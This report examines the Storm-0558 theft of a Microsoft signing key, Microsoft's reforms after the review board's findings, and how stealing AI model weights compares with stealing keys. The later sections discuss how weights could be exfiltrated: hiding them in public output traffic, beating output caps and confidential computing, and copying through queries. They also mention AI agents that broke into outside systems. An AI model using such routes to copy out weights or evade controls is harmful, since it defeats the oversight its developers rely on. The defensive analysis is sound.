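Because Microsoft was missing logs, the Board separately recommended that cloud companies record every access to their private keys and to the systems that hold them, and examine the records continuously. They should keep the records for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Some especially valuable logs may be worth keeping for ten years or more.

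The two-year minimum for keeping logs is much safer if it runs from the day a key stops working, rather than from the expiry date on its certificate. The stolen key's certificate gave an expiry date of 4 April 2021, so a company counting from that date could have deleted the logs on 4 April 2023, about ten weeks before the State Department noticed the intrusion. Counting from the day Microsoft's services stopped accepting the key would have preserved the logs until mid-2025.

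The Board also faulted the government. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for agencies, did not consistently require sound management of keys or login tokens. The Board recommended that FedRAMP review widely used services more often, and that CISA ask the major cloud companies each year which controls they had adopted. CISA would publish the answers and name any company that refused to answer.

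### Microsoft's response and the Board's independence

In his written testimony to the House committee, *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* (Smith, 2024), Smith accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. Microsoft also began a programme of reforms. Under questioning, however, Smith rejected the Board's conclusion that Microsoft had drifted away from the priorities in Gates's email. He said instead that Microsoft had hired so many security specialists that other employees came to leave the work to them. When a congressman complained that the State Department had found the intrusion before Microsoft did, Smith replied that "that's the way it should work", because no single organisation can see everything.

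Smith also questioned the Board's membership, saying it was "probably a mistake to put on the board people who work for competitors" of the company under review. In Senate testimony that January, Herr (2024) had listed Google, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon among the employers of the Board's seven industry members. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) reports that another member of the House committee later responded that employees of Microsoft's competitors had not taken part in the review.

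The available records mostly support that correction. The Department of Homeland Security excluded four Board members because of possible conflicts of interest, and CISA says its ethics lawyers found no conflict among the remaining twelve. Heather Adkins of Google, the Board's deputy chair, stepped aside because Google competes with Microsoft. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks are also missing from the report's list of participants. Both were members until May 2024, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DHS, CISA Name New Cyber Safety Review Board Members*. They were probably among the four excluded, but neither the Board nor CISA has published the full list.

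Eight of the twelve participants were government officials. The other four came from a bank, Verizon, a non-profit security organisation and a policy institute. None worked for Google, Amazon or Oracle. Dmitri Alperovitch, who replaced Adkins as deputy chair for the review, ran the policy institute but had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software. CrowdStrike was also one of the 20 organisations that gave evidence.

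A better objection is that the Board's footnotes attribute its descriptions of the systems at Google, Amazon and Oracle to meetings with those companies, which all had a commercial interest in looking safer than Microsoft. The Board does not report testing any of the systems. Smith told the committee he did not believe the Board had shared the companies' statements with Microsoft, though he was not certain. The claim that competitors would have blocked or detected the same attack depends on this evidence, but the findings about Microsoft's key do not, since they rest largely on what Microsoft itself told the Board.

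## What Microsoft and the US government changed after the review

Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, five months before the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published the Board's report. In May 2024, a month after the report, chief executive Satya Nadella made security the company's top priority. Nearly all the evidence about what has changed since then comes from Microsoft.

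### Four progress reports

The programme covers much more than signing keys. Microsoft's second progress report, *Securing our future* (2025), published that April, listed five objectives as nearing completion. Its third, the *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025), listed five of 28 as nearing completion and none as finished. Its fourth, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), listed three as having reached their target, three as nearing completion and twelve as having made significant progress. The number finished or nearly finished therefore rose from five to six in 15 months. That looks slow, though Microsoft also widened some objectives during that time.

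The figures most relevant to the 2023 theft are these:

| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing keys stored in HSMs and rotated automatically | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Signing service for personal accounts moved to machines with encrypted memory | – | Complete | Complete |
| The same move for work accounts | – | Under way | About 95% |
| Work login tokens for Microsoft's own applications checked with standard code | Over 73% | 90% | Over 94% |

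### Where Microsoft now keeps its signing keys

The most important change, which came early, was to how Microsoft manages its signing keys. According to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), the company now generates and stores the keys for both personal and work accounts in HSMs and rotates them automatically, in both its public cloud and its US government clouds. Every key in use by then had been created in the new system, so any older key that Storm-0558 might also have copied should no longer work.

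Microsoft had promised in an earlier paper, *Secure Identities*, that consumer keys would move "in the near future" to the automated system already used for work accounts. This promise mattered most because the key Storm-0558 stole was a consumer key that Microsoft had stopped rotating by hand.

Microsoft also promised to protect keys in memory. Keys that never leave an HSM shouldn't need this, so the signing programs probably load keys from the HSM into their own memory, perhaps because an HSM could not keep up with the number of logins. Microsoft chose to protect the keys with confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that somebody who controls the physical server can't read it. An intruder who took over the software inside the virtual machine would be harder to stop, though Microsoft said it aimed to keep the keys safe even then.

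In April 2025 Microsoft said these improvements helped to block "the attack vectors that we suspect the actor used" in 2023. The word "suspect" is appropriate because nobody knows how the key got out. Microsoft has also restricted access to crash dumps from its production systems, closing off the route it considers most likely, and it now alerts staff whenever anyone interacts with the systems that hold signing keys.

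The standard code addresses the other fault of 2023, the missing check that let a consumer key open work email. In November 2025, it handled 94 percent of work login tokens for Microsoft's own applications. The rest went through other code, which may well make the same check. The figure excludes applications written by other companies, which were Wiz's main concern in 2023.

Microsoft has made less definite progress on limiting the harm from future key thefts. By September 2024, it had begun to detect forged login tokens by checking for private details that genuine tokens contain, much as the Board suggested, but only a few services used the method. By November 2025, Microsoft reported "high coverage" for checking critical login tokens against stored records. It had also divided many types of key so that each key covers less, but with "scope limited for sensitive keys". If that means the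 most powerful keys are the least divided, a single theft could still affect many customers.

### Who checked

Microsoft assessed its own response to the Board in September 2024. Of the 17 recommendations it considered relevant to itself, it marked 13 as in progress and two, both on corporate culture, as complete. It said it was "eager to collaborate" on the other two. The recommendation covering signing keys was still in progress, although the work on HSMs and rotation was finished.

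No outside body is known to have verified where Microsoft keeps its login keys or how often it changes them. The closest review is by the security company IOActive, whose *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) examined a Microsoft service that stores signed claims in a ledger designed to be unalterable. Such a ledger can help expose signatures that the key's owner never made, but it is separate from the system that signs logins. Trade publications such as SecurityWeek reported Microsoft's figures on keys without testing them.

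The figures may still be accurate. Microsoft would take a serious legal and commercial risk by inventing them, and some are unflattering, such as the share still on other code. But in 2023 the company published a confident account of the theft and left it uncorrected for six months, so customers have some reason to want an outside check.

### Free logs for customers, longer logs for Microsoft

In July 2023, soon after the intrusion became public, Microsoft said it would give ordinary customers the detailed records of email access that it had reserved for premium licences. By September 2024 it had removed the licence requirement for its Microsoft 365 audit logs and extended free storage from 90 days to 180.

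If the Commerce Department had had 180 days of logs when Microsoft alerted it on 23 June 2023, it could have searched back to late December 2022, well before the first known break-in on 15 May. Keeping logs for longer still requires someone to review them for signs of a break-in.

Microsoft also set a two-year minimum retention period for its own security logs. Under a flat two-year limit, any records of the April 2021 crash would have expired two months before the State Department reported the breach. For its login systems, however, Microsoft says it keeps records for the whole life of the current signing keys. Frequent key rotation also reduces the problem, because records of a key that lasts a few months will remain available for well over a year after the key is retired.

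Elsewhere, Microsoft's logging work is unfinished. In November 2025, 72 percent of services fully met the company's standard for what to record and how, and six of the seven main log categories met the minimum storage period.

### Staff, pay and delayed features

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the House committee in June 2024 that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the programme. In April 2025, Microsoft described the effort to date as 34,000 engineers working for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. A Portuguese press release from Microsoft (2026) put the team at 35,000. If each engineer cost $200,000 a year, the first 11 months would have cost about $6 billion. Most of that would not be the cost of losing one key, because the programme also includes work such as replacing passwords and counting network devices, and some of the engineers would have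 been doing security work anyway.

Microsoft calls its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, from the technology site Thurrott, rejects that claim because Microsoft kept developing its core software, whereas it had paused that work for a security drive in 2002. The site still thought the company seemed sincere. The Board had suggested that Microsoft's leaders give new features lower priority until security had substantially improved. The best-known delay was to Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots. Microsoft postponed its general release on the day Smith testified, after researchers had criticised its security.

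Smith also told the committee that from July 2024, one third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year just ending and got $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose by 63 percent to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards. The bonus rule gives executives a reason to care about security, but a small one compared with their share awards.

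### The Russian intrusion disclosed in January 2024

Two later incidents suggest how far the reforms reach. In late November 2023, about three weeks after Microsoft announced the programme, a group it calls Midnight Blizzard broke into its corporate network. The US government attributes the group to Russia's SVR.

The intruders tried common passwords on many accounts until one worked. The account belonged to an old test tenant (one organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud) and did not require a second proof of identity. From there they took over a forgotten test application that still had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They used it to create more applications and gave these permission to open any corporate mailbox. They then read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff, partly to find out what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected the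 intruders on 12 January 2024 and disclosed the intrusion a week later.

In March Microsoft added that the group was using secrets found in those emails to try to gain more access, and had accessed some source code. Customers had sent Microsoft some of the secrets by email, and CISA ordered US agencies to replace any that were exposed. The group is not known to have obtained a signing key.

Midnight Blizzard's intrusion came three weeks into the reform programme, too early to judge whether the programme worked, so it is better evidence of what the programme had to fix. Much of the later work aimed to close similar routes into Microsoft's systems. By September 2024 Microsoft had deleted 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) puts the number of deleted applications at 1.4 million. It also says that 98.7 percent of credentials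 are now isolated, up from about 94 percent in April 2025, so that a thief can't use them to move from one part of the company's systems to another. The remaining 1.3 percent could still matter, because Midnight Blizzard needed only one forgotten application.

### Keys stolen from SharePoint servers in July 2025

The keys stolen in the SharePoint attacks belonged to customers rather than Microsoft. SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The attacks affected only customers who ran it on their own servers, not those who used the version in Microsoft's cloud.

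When one of these servers sends a page to a browser, it includes a hidden block of data recording the state of the page's buttons and boxes. The browser returns the block with the user's next click. To prevent tampering, the server adds a short code computed from the data and the validation key, a shared secret like a SecurID seed. When the block comes back, the server recomputes the code and, if the two match, unpacks the data and acts on it. A malicious block can make the server run commands as it unpacks the data, so only the secrecy of the validation key keeps a stranger from controlling the server.

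The attackers first sent a request that bypassed the server's login check. They then used a second flaw to place a small page on the server that only read out its keys. With the validation key, an attacker could build a malicious block at any later time, add a correct code and send it to the server, which would accept the block as its own.

Microsoft's fix closed the two flaws, but installing it alone did not stop attackers from using keys they had already stolen. Microsoft told customers to install the update, replace the keys and then restart the web server software so that the new keys took effect. The update had to come first because an attacker could have stolen the new keys from a server that was still vulnerable.

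Microsoft had tried to fix the flaws on 8 July, but attackers found ways around the fixes. Eye Security, a Dutch company, discovered the mass attacks on 18 July, and Microsoft issued complete fixes over the next few days. Microsoft blamed two groups that it links to the Chinese state, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon. It also named Storm-2603, a group that used the access to spread ransomware and that Microsoft believed, with medium confidence, was based in China. Other attackers soon began exploiting the flaws too. Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems, and the victims included the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. China denied involvement.

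These thefts should not count against Microsoft's reforms to its cloud keys, because the attackers took each validation key from the server of the organisation that owned it. The key worked only for that organisation, and Microsoft's HSMs had no part in protecting it. If anything, the episode reflects well on the cloud version.

But the Secure Future Initiative is also meant to improve how Microsoft designs and repairs its products, and the attacks are evidence that it fell short there. The July fix was incomplete. Microsoft had also already warned, in February 2025, that an attacker had used a publicly available key to run code on a web server in this way, and that it had found more than 3,000 such keys online. Five months later, SharePoint still kept its keys where a page running on the server could read them.

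A partial fix had the same limitation in the closest known case of 2026, the leak of HashiCorp's release keys in December.

### What the government did with the Board's advice

The Board also asked for changes in government, but few have followed. The clearest result is a draft guide from NIST and CISA on protecting login tokens and the keys that sign them, written in response to an executive order President Biden signed in January 2025. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes it as voluntary guidance for cloud companies and the federal agencies that buy from them. The guide covers much of what went wrong at Microsoft, including key protection and how long a login token should last, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

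CISA is not known to have begun the yearly survey of cloud companies' controls that the Board recommended. The survey would have let the public compare Microsoft's claims with its competitors', even without an inspection. The Board also wanted FedRAMP to review widely used services more often. FedRAMP began an overhaul in 2025, but mainly to approve services faster through automation.

### How the Board ended

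DHS dismissed all the Board's members on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office. Acting secretary Benjamine Huffman ended the memberships of the department's advisory committees in a memo, citing "eliminating the misuse of resources" as the reason (quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*).

Huffman could do this with a memo because no statute established the Board. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have changed that and given members from outside government two-year terms, but Congress never passed it.

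The dismissal stopped a review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telecoms companies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than four months later, four Democratic senators wrote to the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, to demand the Board's return. They argued that without it, the public would never get a full account of how the intruders got in. Troy Edgar, the deputy secretary, had told senators in February that the department would rebuild the Board "at the right time". A leading House Republican on cybersecurity had asked for a review of the Board's activities.

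Not all supporters wanted the old Board back. Dmitri Alperovitch, its deputy chair for the Microsoft review, said a new board should be independent and have full-time members. That would also address Smith's complaint about competitors.

By late 2026 DHS was not known to have appointed a new Board, and Congress had two proposals for a successor. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes one that Democratic Senator Ed Markey introduced in September, after AI agents run by several companies had broken into outside systems. It would create a five-member board whose members would each serve five years. The president would choose them, subject to Senate approval, and neither party could hold more than three of the seats. Unlike the old Board, it could subpoena witnesses. But it would mainly investigate intrusions by AI agents into federal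 systems or critical infrastructure, so a theft by human spies, like Storm-0558's, might fall outside its remit.

The second proposal, a bipartisan bill from November, would create a review board for cybersecurity and AI. The bill's sponsors also want closer coordination between CISA and technology companies, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

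## How far a file of AI model weights resembles a stolen key

Anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights and suitable computers can run the model. The best-known study of how to protect weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND. It cites dozens of intrusions, including Stuxnet, DigiNotar, SolarWinds and Storm-0558, as evidence of what thieves can do.

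### How RAND uses the key thefts

RAND uses past intrusions to show that methods a weight thief might try have already worked elsewhere, but it does not argue that weights are a kind of key. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, then listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories, ranging from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They included a method if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

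One of the 38 attack methods RAND lists is obtaining a secret that undermines a whole system of trust, even if the secret doesn't belong to the victim. RAND's examples include DigiNotar. It lists Storm-0558 under attacks on suppliers, because the theft of a key held by Microsoft can expose companies that rely on it. In both cases the stolen key is a means to something else. A stolen key could also help a thief obtain weights, since RAND advises AI companies to encrypt stored weights, and a thief who copied the encrypted file would still need the key.

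RAND also defines five security levels by which attackers a system can probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops most professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 4 stops most routine operations by the leading state-backed groups, and level 5 stops most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged level 5 impossible to reach with existing products.

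The experts largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 require, but not on what the top two levels require. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Size and copying time

RAND wrote in 2024 that some leading models already took up a terabyte (a million megabytes) or more, compared with a kilobyte or two for a signing key. The RSA theft illustrates the difference. According to WIRED, the thieves took about nine hours to copy the seeds, or about 20 kilobytes a second for the full 640 megabytes.

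At that speed, a one-terabyte file would take about 1.6 years. But the RSA thieves were probably limited by how they drew seeds from the server, not by RSA's internet connection. At one gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, the same file would take a little over two hours. A thief who spread the copying over 30 days would need about 3 megabits a second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream.

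| Speed | Signing key (1.7 kilobytes) | RSA's seeds (640 megabytes) | Reduced copy of the weights (100 gigabytes) | Full weights (1 terabyte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 15 seconds | 67 days | 29 years | 285 years |
| 20 kilobytes a second | Under a second | 9 hours | 59 days | 1.6 years |
| 3.1 megabits a second | Under a second | 28 minutes | 3 days | 30 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | Under a second | 5 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |

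These figures assume that the thieves copied data at a steady speed and took a seed for every one of 40 million fobs, although one account says they got only about half the data. With half the seeds, their speed would have been about 10 kilobytes a second, and transferring the terabyte at that speed would take more than three years.

The table includes a reduced copy because a thief may not need the whole file. Companies often store each weight in 16 bits, but RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Many models are also divided into parts, only some of which process any given word, and RAND thought that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size of the file is at most a tenth of its actual size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*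 (2026) argues that heavy compression makes weights easier to steal.

The know-how behind a model is much more compact than its weights, and so closer in size to a key. A researcher can memorise the structure of a model or a better way of training one. A later RAND report lists 44 ways to steal such insights and finds that the insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread among so many people and documents.

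### What limits on outgoing traffic can do

Because model weights are so large, a company can try to prevent their theft over a network by capping how much data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than that, whatever method they used and whether or not anyone noticed them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of requirements for RAND's level 5, calls for hardware that enforces such a cap on data leaving the sealed-off area where the weights are kept.

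RAND gives the example of a server that lets researchers run any program on the weights but returns only 400 kilobytes of results an hour. At that rate, copying out a terabyte of weights would take 285 years. Copying out a signing key would take 15 seconds, so limits of this kind do little to protect keys.

A cap on outgoing data is harder to set for a system that serves the public. Suppose a company answers 100,000 people at once and sends each of them 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes a token. That is 20 megabytes a second, or about 1.7 terabytes a day. A thief who wanted to take a one-terabyte model in 30 days could hide it in about 2 percent of that traffic. The company could not set the cap below the model's size without cutting off its customers, and images or video would add far more traffic. The SL5 standard says that the cap works only if the model is much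 larger than the output that has to leave, and that companies otherwise need different controls.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both sides may be right about different systems, since a very low cap is workable for a research server but not for a popular chatbot.

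Researchers have since proposed ways to narrow the gap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text usually compresses much better than weights, so a company that compresses its answers can set a lower cap on outgoing data. It suggests that the most capable model might answer only short, size-limited questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's output for signs that it is carrying stolen weights. It also recommends that servers send data out only in reply to outside requests, and says that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, already limits outgoing traffic.

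Caps on network transfers do not stop a person from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a drive smaller than a matchbox can hold a terabyte. RAND's security level 3 therefore allows unrestricted work on weights only on isolated machines, in rooms where nobody may bring in or take out electronic storage.

Generous allowances can also weaken a cap on output. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each get a gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take out a 100-gigabyte copy of the weights, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months.

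### Cancelling a key and recalling a model

An owner who learns that a key has been stolen can at least try to cancel it. This may take months, as it did with RSA's fobs, or fail on many computers, as it did with Realtek's certificate. But Microsoft made its stolen key useless for government email within days of learning how the thieves were getting in.

A company cannot revoke stolen model weights as it can a stolen key. A key works only because other computers accept it, and they can stop accepting it. A thief can run a model on their own machines without any other computer's approval. The closest parallel among the earlier cases is the SIM card key, because a new card does not protect calls that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

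Key rotation has no real equivalent for model weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* considers "moving target" defences, which change a system so often that what an intruder has learned goes out of date. These might hinder a thief who is still looking for the weights or copying them, but they can't affect a finished copy.

A stolen key usually comes to light only when the thief uses it, as Microsoft's did. A terabyte of model weights leaving a network is much easier to spot than a key, at least if the thief copies it quickly. After that, the thief can run the model in a closed building for years without contacting the owner's systems, so the owner is less likely to notice its use.

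One partial remedy is a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner recognise a copy. The owner would first have to get hold of the suspected copy, which is unlikely if a spy agency keeps it for its own use. A watermark would be more useful against a company that put the stolen model on sale.

### Where the weights are kept

An ordinary hardware security module (HSM) can protect a signing key but not a model. Signing takes one short calculation with one small number, while a large model does billions of multiplications for every token and needs many powerful processors with the weights in their memory. RAND recommends developing HSM-like devices for AI.

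Weights are also used in many more places than a well-kept key. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the service offered to the public, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. Researchers may make extra copies and forget them, as Bit9 forgot a virtual machine with an old key on it. At level 3, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own programs on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. That is far more people than the handful NIST's draft guide recommends for a key. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

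The nearest substitute for an HSM is confidential computing, the encrypted-memory technique that Microsoft now uses for the programs that sign login tokens. For a model, it would work roughly like this:

1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a separate system.
2. A server loads the program that runs the model into a protected area of memory.
3. The processor computes a digest of that program and signs a statement of it, using a private key built into the chip.
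4. The separate system checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the approved program. If both are right, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and uses them to answer questions.

An intruder who took over the rest of the server would see only scrambled data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was a strategic next step for protecting weights, although it was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024.

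Confidential computing protects the weights from everything outside the approved program, so the program itself has to be safe. RAND gives the example of seemingly harmless code that returns a single weight when given its number. Someone could run it repeatedly until they had the whole model. The arrangement also relies on the chip maker. If a thief stole the keys the manufacturer uses to vouch for its chips, they could disguise an ordinary computer as a protected one and request the decryption key. The manufacturer's keys would then be a master secret for every AI company that used the chips.

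Confidential computing also does not stop an intruder from using the model where it is. At Adobe, intruders obtained genuine signatures without ever seeing the signing key. Someone who hijacked an AI company's internal accounts could likewise query an unreleased model, perhaps without the safeguards applied to the public. As at Adobe, the owner could end this by shutting the intruder out.

### How long stolen weights stay useful

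A stolen key keeps its full value until its owner replaces it. Microsoft's seven-year-old key opened mailboxes as well as a new one would have. Stolen weights keep working indefinitely, but the advantage they give shrinks as newer models are released. A low cap on outbound traffic is therefore useful even if it only slows a theft, because a thief who needed 1.6 years to copy a model would probably end up with one that several competitors had overtaken.

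A model that can help a user attack computer networks or make a weapon can still do so after a better one appears. A state might also study a stolen model to learn how its owner built it, or use it to help train its own models.

Running a model takes expensive hardware, but far less than training one. To hold a terabyte of weights, a thief would need at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or four for a version reduced to a quarter of the size. Serving millions of users would take many more. The need for hardware would stop most individuals but would be unlikely to stop a government. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

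### Leaks, and copying through a model's answers

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a state. Meta had been giving its model to approved researchers when somebody posted it online, so that leak was more like the loss of a seed disc held by an RSA customer than the break-in at RSA.

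The best-documented government concern so far is distillation rather than theft of weights. In distillation, someone puts a great many questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as a way to capture a model's outputs and reasoning. The copier gets an imitation without ever accessing the weights, so these campaigns are not evidence that the firms could have stolen the file.

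Querying a model repeatedly can sometimes reveal part of its weights. Researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether attackers could recover much more this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND compares the problem to attacks on the first algorithm that mobile networks used to authenticate SIM cards. Its designers meant it to keep the card's key secret, but an attacker could work out the key by querying the card enough times. A model has far more numbers to recover than a SIM card's key, but it isn't designed to hide them.

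Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends detecting attempts to copy a model by querying it and limiting how fast customers can send queries, if the threat proves realistic. It adds that a model's refusals to answer might stop a copier from reproducing the model's most dangerous abilities.

### What AI companies say they can withstand

In 2023, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported on RAND's early findings. OpenAI responded that outsiders could reach its most capable models only through an online interface, so the weights stayed under control. A hardware security module (HSM) works on the same principle, letting users apply a key without getting a copy of it, but OpenAI's response addressed only access by customers, not theft by intruders.

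Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of its models promised that a future security standard, called ASL-4, would protect weights against theft by states. AI Lab Watch, a website critical of the industry's safety record, replied that without a plan the promise amounted to "trust us". It also objected that Anthropic's existing standard made an exception for insiders with access to systems that process weights. Many outside attackers can take over an insider's computer, so the exception leaves weights exposed to them too.

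By August 2026 Anthropic had acknowledged the gap in a risk report. It wrote that sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of new zero-days, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, that no leading developer could withstand them, and that it was investing heavily to change this. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the report alongside a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026, whose sources placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, said that neither was fully at level 3.

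Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair about the exact level, since much of what separates one level from the next can't be seen from outside. It matters less for the main question, because Anthropic also says in its own report that its defences are not built to stop capable states. OpenAI had not replied, and Reuters could not confirm the story.

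An earlier talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Security*, gave a more generous estimate. The speaker guessed that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3 and that the most advanced might have begun on level 4, but noted that none of this was public.

AI companies are trying to improve their security and have been recruiting former American intelligence staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, are working on a plan for level 5. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wants the US government to organise a national effort to reach that level (Nevo, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security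 adviser who was among the experts RAND consulted, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and that the law should require it.

### Two readings of the record

Past key thefts can support the view that a determined state will eventually get in. RAND notes that US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft all suffered serious breaches despite spending heavily on security. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. If so, the known thefts are a poor sample because they over-represent cases where the thieves were careless or unlucky.

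The same history can also suggest that the thieves depended on their victims' mistakes. RSA kept seeds it had already delivered and let an internet-connected server fetch them. Bit9 left an old key on an ordinary machine, and Microsoft stopped rotating its keys by hand before it had an automatic replacement. Lockheed Martin, which had prepared for intruders with valid logins, says it lost nothing. Some of the methods were also fairly ordinary. The RSA break-in began with a recruitment email, one zero-day and a six-year-old remote-control program. RAND expects a company at level 3 to assume that its attackers have zero-days.

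Hindsight favours the view that break-ins are preventable, because investigators can find a mistake behind almost any of them. But a company with thousands of servers will always have a neglected one somewhere, and it may not be able to fix every fault in time, even if each is fixable. The view that attackers will eventually get in has a different bias, since failed attacks seldom make the news. Microsoft's case doesn't settle which view is right, because nobody knows how the key got out.

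Even if the second view is right about keys, it is less reassuring about weights. Some of the worst mistakes in these cases affected what a thief could do after the theft. If Microsoft had retired its key on schedule, for example, the thief could not have used it to open government mailboxes. An AI company has no comparable way to make stolen weights useless, so it has to prevent them from being copied.
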